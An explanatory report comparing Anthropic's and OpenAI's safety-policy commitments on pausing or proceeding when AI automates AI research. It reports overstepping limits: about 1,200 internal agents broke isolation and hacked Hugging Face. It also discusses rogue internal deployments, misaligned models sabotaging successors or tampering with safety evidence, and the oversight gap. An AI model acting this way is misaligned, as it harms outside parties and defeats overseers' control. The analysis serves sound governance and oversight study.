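# Stopping or continuing with stronger safeguards when AI can automate AI research

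## What is the automation threshold, and what could a developer stop when it is crossed?

Leading AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety policies that list capabilities that would oblige them to take extra precautions, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to do AI research. The automation threshold is the point at which AI speeds up or takes over AI research enough that a developer has promised to act. Anthropic sets its threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, according to the paraphrase of its policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). On 10 November 2026, the company told prospective shareholders that it had met this threshold, Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Depending on the wording of a policy,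 such an announcement may oblige a company to halt some of its work, or only to continue with stronger safeguards.

### From writing code to choosing experiments

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers think up ideas and choose which to pursue. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines, while monitoring for failures. Then they analyse the results, which leads to new ideas. Automation can mean anything from asking a model for hypotheses to handing all four stages to a team of AI agents.

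Coding was the first part of AI research to be largely automated. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude also became good at experiments that someone else had specified. Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code had, so the change from one model to the next is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

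People still lead in deciding what to work on. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the agents by how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

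Anthropic also selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. This selection favored the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen a good next step, the models won only about 20% of the time.

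AI research is automated gradually, so a developer has to choose the point at which to set its threshold. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described an early stage in which AI speeds up everyone's work, a later one in which it handles whole sub-tasks under human direction, and a last one in which it completes research cycles alone. A company can be in trouble before it reaches the last stage, which is the one people usually picture. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk reports, faulted Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

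Doubling overall progress also probably takes much more than a doubling of researchers' labour. Cotra, who works at METR, starts from the two things that make models more capable, which are more computing power for training and better algorithms that get more out of it. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double; she uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour × compute, so with compute fixed, doubling or tripling output takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up faster, and she guesses that sustaining a doubling now takes about a tenfold labour speed-up, though she calls that very uncertain. If she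 is roughly right, researchers at a company that crosses a threshold of doubled progress already rely on AI for most of their output.

### Why developers treat it as a danger point

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better systems. Software improvements feed back almost immediately, whereas better chips must first be manufactured.

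Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the automated workforce, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and above 1 it accelerates. Estimates of *r* from historical data on three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stylised calculation based on limited data. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow progress, as could training runs, which can each take three months or more.

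Even a much milder acceleration leaves the company less time to test each model before the next one, and everyone outside the company less time to prepare. Some defences cannot speed up much. For example, people have to manufacture, ship and inject each dose of a vaccine, while a virus copies itself.

Developers could also lose oversight of their own research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Automated researchers produce more code and more decisions to check, and each decision may matter more, while the humans, no longer doing the work, forget the details that would help them spot mistakes. Automation could also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave fuller logs than people do and can help with the checking. So far, however, Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck.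 Misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, makes the gap worse. A misaligned model that helps build its successor could pass on the fault or plant new ones, with fewer people in a position to notice.

### How it differs from a weapons threshold

Policies with thresholds go back to September 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR defined a responsible scaling policy as one that states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying AI systems or scaling up their capabilities until those measures improve. It wanted these policies to cover five things: limits (which observations would show that scaling had become unsafe), protections, evaluation procedures that detect the warning signs in time, a response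 that includes readiness to pause, and accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer follows its policy. Anthropic issued its own Responsible Scaling Policy the same month.

METR's main illustration was a model that could help someone build a bioweapon. The developer would have to stop all users, inside or outside the company, from getting that help, and stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With both safeguards in place, it could keep offering the model to everyone else. The danger comes from malicious users and thieves, and the developer loses little by shutting them out.

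Very little of this applies to automated research. Weight security still matters, because a thief would get the automated researchers too. But the developer itself uses the model to speed up research, as intended, so withholding the product does not remove the risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the systems behind the speed-up were internal models the company had not released. In the study of researchers' views, many interviewees expected leading developers to keep their most capable models in-house.

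AI models can also do harm before release, while they are used only inside the company. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were each supposed to be working through cybersecurity tests in isolation. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite this episode as a warning. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running on their own without human knowledge.

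The other difference is commercial. Every AI company wants its model to be good at AI research, which would give it what Chan, Winter and colleagues call a major competitive edge, whereas none wants its model to be good at making pathogens. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons may well be sincere, but a halt at this threshold would still mean giving up what the company guards most closely.

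### Four things a developer can halt

A developer that promises to "pause" may mean stopping any of four activities. One is starting a larger training run, the months-long process of passing enormous amounts of data through a new model and adjusting its weights. Without the next run, the developer would not get the next generation of model, but it could still use the one that crossed the threshold.

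A developer can also keep improving a model by repeatedly training it further after the main run, so stopping this later training is a separate step. METR recognized this in 2023 and defined scaling broadly to include fine-tuning (further training on selected data), better prompting and better tools.

Internal use in research is the third activity a developer could stop, and it is the source of the acceleration. If a company freezes all training but lets its researchers keep using the model, they will go on finding better algorithms. The company can apply these when training resumes and so make up part of the lost time. Halting internal use would prevent this, but it would also slow the whole laboratory and take the model away from safety researchers. A company could instead pause only specific AI research workloads. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments, data-centre operators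 and AI companies prepare options for doing this.

The remaining option is to stop public release. Release is the easiest activity for outsiders to observe, but it has the least to do with this particular risk. Withholding a model keeps it from people who would misuse it and from rival developers who would use it in their own research, but it does not slow the developer that holds it.

### Three kinds of rule

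A developer can promise three different things about any of these activities. Suppose an invented model, Heron, crosses the automation threshold on 1 March. The developer's policy calls for safeguards, such as stronger protection of the weights and a written argument that the risks from misalignment are low, and the developer finishes them on 1 June. The rule covers training and internal use.

Under an unconditional stop, Heron is idle in April. Nobody trains it further and no researcher works with it. It is still idle in July, because finishing the safeguards does not lift the halt. Lifting it takes some other event, such as a government decision or a change of policy.

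A conditional pause has the same effect in April. It begins when Heron crosses the threshold without its safeguards and ends on 1 June, when they are in place.

Under a duty to proceed with safeguards, Heron spends April doing research. The developer has to work on the protections, perhaps to a deadline, and may meanwhile be using Heron to write the code for Heron's successor. If research is moving twice as fast overall, the three months from March to June produce roughly as much progress as six months used to. Missing the deadline would break the developer's promise but would not by itself require it to stop.

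A conditional pause and a duty to proceed with safeguards differ only between March and June. If the developer had finished the safeguards in February, neither would ever have required a halt. If it had never finished them, the conditional pause would have worked like an unconditional stop, and the duty to proceed would have let Heron run indefinitely. The difference between the two policies therefore depends heavily on how hard the required safeguards are to achieve. Many policies take the form of an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to have safeguard Y in place if a model reaches capability X. This wording leaves open what happens while Y is missing, which is one reason critics and defenders disagree about whether "if-then" amounts to "then continue".

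In 2023, METR described a conditional pause, which it expected to be long for a model able to automate AI research. The protections such a model would need seemed to METR very far from anything then achievable. They might have to wait for major advances in the basic science of AI safety, whose timing nobody could predict, and METR suggested that a policy "might commit to an indefinite pause" until then. Under such a policy, Heron would pause in March with no date for resuming.

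The same text allowed an exception. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it thought the risks from its rivals' continued scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other means of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking this exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

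## What has Anthropic promised to do at the threshold?

Anthropic has issued nine editions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. In the first, it promised to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, but it had no firm threshold for AI research. From October 2024 it had one, and it promised that if a model crossed it, the company would stop training more capable models until it could protect the weights. Since February 2026, crossing the threshold has not by itself required Anthropic to stop anything. The company now promises to improve its safeguards, publish its view of the risks and explain why it is going ahead, and it may still choose to pause.

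### 2023: pause until the safeguards exist

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level required containment measures before Anthropic trained or stored such a model, and deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, used it. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. It used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

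Anthropic also said it would test a model for the next level's dangerous capabilities every three months, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It meant the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which those capabilities would appear. If a model triggered a test, training could continue only if the next level's containment measures were ready. Otherwise, training would stop while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they could write better tests, amend the policy and resume. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its senior executives would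 decide whether to delete them.

This is a conditional pause, under which Heron would stop in March and start again in June. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to wait. It foresaw that it might loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

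But in 2023 AI research was not one of the triggers. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. "Autonomous AI research" appeared only in what Anthropic called an early guess at ASL-4. It meant a model whose weights would be a massive boost to a malicious AI development programme. Anthropic was worried that someone who stole the weights would speed up their research, and did not mention Anthropic's own research speeding up.

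Anthropic guessed that the ASL-4 safeguards would require making the model prohibitively costly to steal, even for a state helped by many Anthropic employees and the model itself. Anthropic thought this would take novel security research and several years of planning. Safety research would also have to advance far enough to support an affirmative case that the models would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. If Anthropic had turned this guess into a rule and kept its commitment to pause, it would have had to stop for an unknown length of time once a model could automate AI research, much like the indefinite pause that METR described the same month.

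Stopping short of a danger point also proved difficult. In its first-year review, which is still in its changelog, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not predict capabilities confidently enough with its techniques. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly at the time. It also admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and in the next version of its policy it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

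### 2024 and 2025: pause training until the weights are secure

Version 2.0, from October 2024, contained the first real threshold for AI research, and Anthropic (2024) gave two ways for a model to cross it. A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which meant two average years of progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from early 2018 to early 2024. Two such years give 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. It measured growth on the world's most capable model, whoever had built it, and would count projected as well as observed growth.

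For a model over this threshold, Anthropic required only the ASL-3 Security Standard, which has to protect weights against most thieves, though not against a state that targets Anthropic specifically. The company "expected" to need more, including stronger security if AI progress accelerated dramatically and a strong affirmative case about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. It had not yet required either.

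Five months later it was more definite. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company split the threshold into two levels:

- **AI R&D-4** was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. It required the ASL-3 Security Standard. In addition, Anthropic "will develop" an affirmative case that identifies the most immediate and relevant risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would draw, as relevant, on evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, and on mitigations such as monitoring.
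- **AI R&D-5** was the ability to cause dramatic acceleration. It required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect the weights from states. Anthropic thought it might need still higher security, and it expected to require an affirmative case here too.

The affirmative case had therefore become a promise at level 4, and protection against states had become a minimum at level 5. Version 2.2 followed in May 2025 and changed one footnote. ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change made the standard somewhat easier to meet, and so a pause somewhat less likely.

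Versions 2.0 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the same rules for a model whose ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would first take an interim measure that gave the same assurance but could be put in place sooner, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network that already met the standard. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It thought this "should rarely be necessary".

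Under a separate rule, Anthropic would not train another model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. It would compare new models with that one during pretraining, the main training run, and pause training if a new model matched it.

Suppose that Heron could do an entry-level researcher's work in March but ASL-3 security would not be ready until June. Under these rules, Anthropic could not have trained an equally capable successor in April. It could still have kept Heron on an isolated network and used it for research all spring, and the acceleration comes from this internal use. Anthropic wrote the rule for pretraining, so it is unclear whether the rule would have stopped further training of Heron itself.

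A missing affirmative case had less effect, because Anthropic did not attach a pause to it. Anthropic said in a footnote that ASL-3 security alone was sufficient to continue training, even if the safeguards on the model's use were unfinished. A stricter reading is possible, because Anthropic listed the affirmative case in its table under "Required Safeguards" and promised elsewhere to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it had met the ASL-3 Required Safeguards. But its criteria for showing this covered only security and deployment, and in February 2026 it described the case as something it had to develop "once models cross" the threshold. Under that schedule, a Heron with secure weights and no affirmative case could have kept working, and Anthropic could have kept training its successor.

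Level 5 was stricter, at least by implication. Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standard in detail, and its steps for missing safeguards covered only ASL-3. However, it allowed itself to deploy or even store a model in just two situations. In the first, the model was far enough below every threshold for ASL-2 protections to be appropriate. In the second, the model had crossed a threshold, ASL-3 safeguards were in place, and the model was far enough from the next thresholds for those safeguards to be appropriate. A model that caused dramatic acceleration and was held under ASL-3 security would fit neither, so the policy, read literally, would have barred Anthropic from even storing it. This was the strongest halt for AI research in any edition, and Anthropic never had to apply it.

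The 2024 and 2025 editions also required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, or else to act as though the model had crossed it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the level 4 threshold, but it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Instead of relying only on those assessments, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

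### 2026: separating plans from recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Four more editions followed, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be the current one. For each capability threshold, a table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do and the measures it recommends to every leading developer. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a developer that paused alone might let less careful rivals set the pace.

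At the automation threshold, which Anthropic now calls "automated R&D in key domains", the company's own plan has five parts:

- It will fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on protecting itself against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will achieve what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or by models.
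- It will systematically assess its models' alignment, partly by examining their internal workings.
- It will build an internal team or system that finds ways around its product safeguards better than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.
- It will publish risk reports on all of this, subject to outside review.

Under the recommendations for the industry, a developer should make "a strong argument" that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing their weights. It should make the same kind of argument about malicious insiders, including its chief executive. It should also argue that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind these arguments,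 so the developer should allow for the possibility that they have tampered with the evidence.

The two safeguards that version 2.1 required of Anthropic itself have moved into the recommendations. Version 2.1 set protection against states as the minimum at level 5. Anthropic now recommends that developers in general make an argument that would likely include such protection, while its own plan is to complete research projects that explore how to reach unprecedented security. Version 2.1 also promised an affirmative case about misalignment at level 4, and the argument most like it is now a recommendation too. Anthropic still promises to assess misalignment and publish what it finds, but not how good the findings have to be. It writes that it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

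Two of the five parts, the complete logging and the internal search for jailbreaks, do set a standard that Anthropic could fail to reach. The logging would help narrow the oversight gap, but the jailbreak search has little to do with automated research. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had completed the jailbreak search goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bug bounties it had run from April to September on its biological weapons safeguards. This work protects against customers who want help with weapons and doesn't change the pace of Anthropic's own research.

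The plan is also less binding than its wording suggests. Anthropic says in a footnote that the column only summarises promises made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. Much of it comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's published list of safety goals. Anthropic describes those goals as "not hard commitments" and expects to change them, though it says it will strive not to lower a goal just because it has missed it. It argues that ambitious but achievable goals force a company to put people and money into safety work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. That may be true, and the early completion of the jailbreak goal is some evidence for it. But a goal of this kind does not specify what the company should do with Heron if it misses the target date.

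### What counts as twice as fast

In version 3.4, the threshold can again be met in two ways. The first is that models can fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from the automation of AI research.

In version 2.1, the trigger for replacing people was one entry-level researcher, and now it is the whole research staff. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Without them, a model that does the work of every junior researcher but leaves senior staff to choose the problems does not meet this threshold unless overall progress also doubles. A separate row of the table partly covers this gap by addressing models that companies rely on heavily and that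 could sabotage the training of their successors. Anthropic's own plan there is also to report on the risk.

Anthropic has rewritten the definition of acceleration more than once. In version 3.0 it referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April.

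The two readings differ greatly. Anthropic illustrates the right one with a baseline year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a year of doubled progress must also give an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. This threefold speedup is the top of Cotra's range for how much faster algorithms would have to improve.

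If AI only doubles researchers' productivity and compute stays the same, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast on Cotra's square-root formula. Over a year they become about 4.7 times as efficient instead of 3 times, and with three times the computing power the total gain is roughly 14-fold. Overall progress would be only about a fifth faster than normal.

By July, Anthropic had also replaced the fixed period of 2018 to 2024 with two baselines, and progress has to be double both. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI did not contribute significantly to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such a contribution, sustained over at least three generations of models, so a period of unusually fast progress for other reasons raises the threshold. Anthropic has to estimate the first baseline itself, from data that outsiders mostly lack.

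Besides doubled progress, the threshold requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. It also has to seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues. The requirement about the cause is lenient, since Anthropic only has to find automation a plausible explanation.

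Anthropic can also declare the threshold met based on a forecast, because the definition covers doubled progress that it "observes or expects". Forecasts also counted in 2024. According to the filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic based its November 2026 determination on what it expects from future models and on "our overall rate of progress". Version 2.0 used the world's most capable model as the measure, so a rival's breakthrough could in principle have triggered Anthropic's safeguards. Version 3.4 refers more loosely to the pace of AI progress, and in November Anthropic judged that pace by its own progress.

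The burden of proof has also changed. Under the older rule, Anthropic had to act as if it had crossed the threshold when it could not tell whether it had. It now considers the threshold met if it "determines" that one of the two conditions holds, so uncertainty no longer counts as crossing it.

### What Anthropic has to do after crossing

Most of Anthropic's obligations under version 3.4 apply whether or not it has crossed the threshold. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose risks from automated research significantly greater than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research in the next regular report. These rules at least cover internal use, which the training pause it promised in 2024 and 2025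 did not.

Each report must include a judgment on whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the analysis is adequate and what happens to development plans. If their decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must also approve the report. Any of these people could stop a project at this point, but Anthropic has not specified any finding that would require them to.

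Crossing the threshold triggers one specific duty. When a risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold, which it calls "highly capable", and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that outsiders could not judge its conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish a commentary. Since April the Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers and to ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic would like reviews to be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but it does not yet require this, so work on the model can continue during the review.

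Even this duty fits awkwardly with the definition of the threshold, because the threshold is defined by an acceleration in progress, while the duty depends on whether a particular model has crossed it. In November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold but maintained that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not. On a literal reading, a company could cross the threshold without having any "highly capable" model to review.

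In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. In version 3.4, it goes slightly further and writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer. That sentence introduces an appendix of commitments that depend on what rival developers do, and it applies to situations the appendix does not cover.

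The April sentence does not bind Anthropic, because a company that had promised nothing would be just as free to pause. It may still be useful inside the company, where an employee who wants to stop a training run can cite it. Anthropic has since used its freedom to pause. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, and that its chief executive said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The policy did not set the length of the delay, so Anthropic could have shortened it without breaking a promise.

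Apart from any requirements in the appendix on rivals, version 3.4 therefore in effect requires Anthropic to proceed with safeguards. Anthropic would keep using Heron while it finished its security projects and logging, though it might have to publish an analysis of Heron's risks by the end of March.

The table compares the editions. "Promised" means that Anthropic undertook to stop something, and "permitted" that it may stop if it chooses.

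| Edition | Trigger | Safeguard | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A model nears the next safety level; AI research is only a guess at ASL-4 | Containment measures for that level | Promised: training stops until the measures are in place |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model automates an entry-level researcher's work, or two average years of progress fit into one | ASL-3 security; Anthropic expects to require an affirmative case | Promised: no training of equally or more capable models without ASL-3 security |
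| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025), level 4 | A model automates an entry-level researcher's work | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case | Promised if security is missing; absent if only the affirmative case is missing |
| 2.1 and 2.2, level 5 | A model causes dramatic acceleration | At least ASL-4 security; Anthropic expects to require an affirmative case | Promised by implication, without a procedure |
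| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of 2018–2024 progress fit into one | Roadmap goals and risk reports; Anthropic recommends stronger measures to the whole industry | Permitted; any commitment to hold back depends on rivals |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The rate of progress in AI capabilities doubles, which is different from researchers' productivity doubling | As in 3.0 | Permitted, now in explicit words |
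| 3.2 and 3.3 (April and May 2026) | As in 3.1 | As in 3.1, with more power for the Trust over outside reviews | Permitted |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace the whole research staff, or progress is double both baselines, plausibly because of automation | Five-part company plan; outside review of heavily redacted reports on models that have crossed | Permitted; Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |

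## What have OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised to do at the threshold?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also set thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research. At the higher of its two thresholds, OpenAI promises to halt development, but only until it has specified the safeguards such a model would need. Google DeepMind requires a company body to approve a written safety argument before such a model goes into wide use, and it recommends strong security for the weights.

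### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI introduced its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each category has a High level, at which a model significantly increases an existing risk, and a Critical level, at which it creates a new kind of threat.

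A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have "security controls meeting High standard", which include strict limits on access, on-call staff who respond to alerts around the clock, and independent audits. OpenAI does not specify which class of attacker these controls should defeat. It says AI may be starting to speed up its own development at this point, so the company needs to be well on the way to the safety research and security required at Critical.

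At the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Its row for self-improvement includes neither requirement, although the risk from automated research comes mainly from internal use. Two provisions elsewhere partly fill the gap. OpenAI counts significant agents that it uses only internally as deployments, and it promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. It also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response whenever a model reaches High or Critical in any category.

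Critical self-improvement means that a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model meets this definition if it satisfies either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a "generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), at a pace that is sustainable for several months.

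A step that takes four weeks at five times the ordinary pace would take about ten weeks at double the ordinary pace, which is Anthropic's threshold. The gap is wider for algorithms alone. By the arithmetic of Anthropic's illustration, doubling overall progress would require three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one year, and quintupling it would require nine.

The requirement to sustain the pace also delays the trigger. At four weeks a generation, a company that waited three months to confirm the pace would have built about three more generations by the time it met the lagging indicator. Only the leading indicator could prompt a halt before the acceleration, and OpenAI has set no test score for it. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a level by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

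### A halt that ends when the standard exists

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Taken literally, this means the halt ends once OpenAI has described sufficient safeguards, possibly well before it has built them. A separate rule then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI could not specify safeguards and then continue without them.

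Suppose again that Heron crosses the threshold on 1 March. If OpenAI's policy had named a safeguard in advance, such as weight security that can withstand attacks by states, work on Heron would stop until engineers had built that safeguard in June. Under the actual wording, OpenAI could write a standard during March, choose protections it could finish by April, and resume then. It would already have the model when it chose them, and would know how long each protection would delay work. If it had written the standard and put the safeguards in place in February, it would not have to halt.

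In 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before it had one. The halt was therefore a stopgap in case a model became Critical before the update, which the company hoped to avoid. The halt still constrains OpenAI somewhat, because development stays stopped unless the company acts. Leaving the safeguards unspecified may also have been more candid than guessing at them, since nobody in 2025 knew what would make a fully automated AI researcher safe. METR had concluded two years earlier that an indefinite pause might be the right response to that ignorance.

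The halt's scope is also unclear. OpenAI titled the relevant passage "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", as if these were separate activities, and the halt applies only to "further development". The company could claim that the halt barred it from training Heron further but not from using Heron to write code for its successor, provided it had adequate safeguards for that internal use. Using Heron for research would add to the risk OpenAI describes at this level, that capabilities grow too fast for its oversight to keep up.

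At OpenAI, the same people would write the standard and decide when the company had met it. A staff Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates appoints its members, makes the final decisions and can decide without the group. Changes to the framework go through the same process. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

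OpenAI's earlier rule, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, was simpler. Only models that scored "high" or below after safeguards could "be developed further", so a Critical model had to wait until safeguards lowered its score. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, and that the new version of the framework let it consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better organised and welcomed its attention to misalignment during internal use. But it also said that OpenAI had generally not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

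### Has any model reached these levels?

OpenAI has not announced a model at the Critical level of self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) put all three models in that family below even High. In September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". Since OpenAI defines Critical as fully autonomous RSI, the statement implies that none of its models had reached that level.

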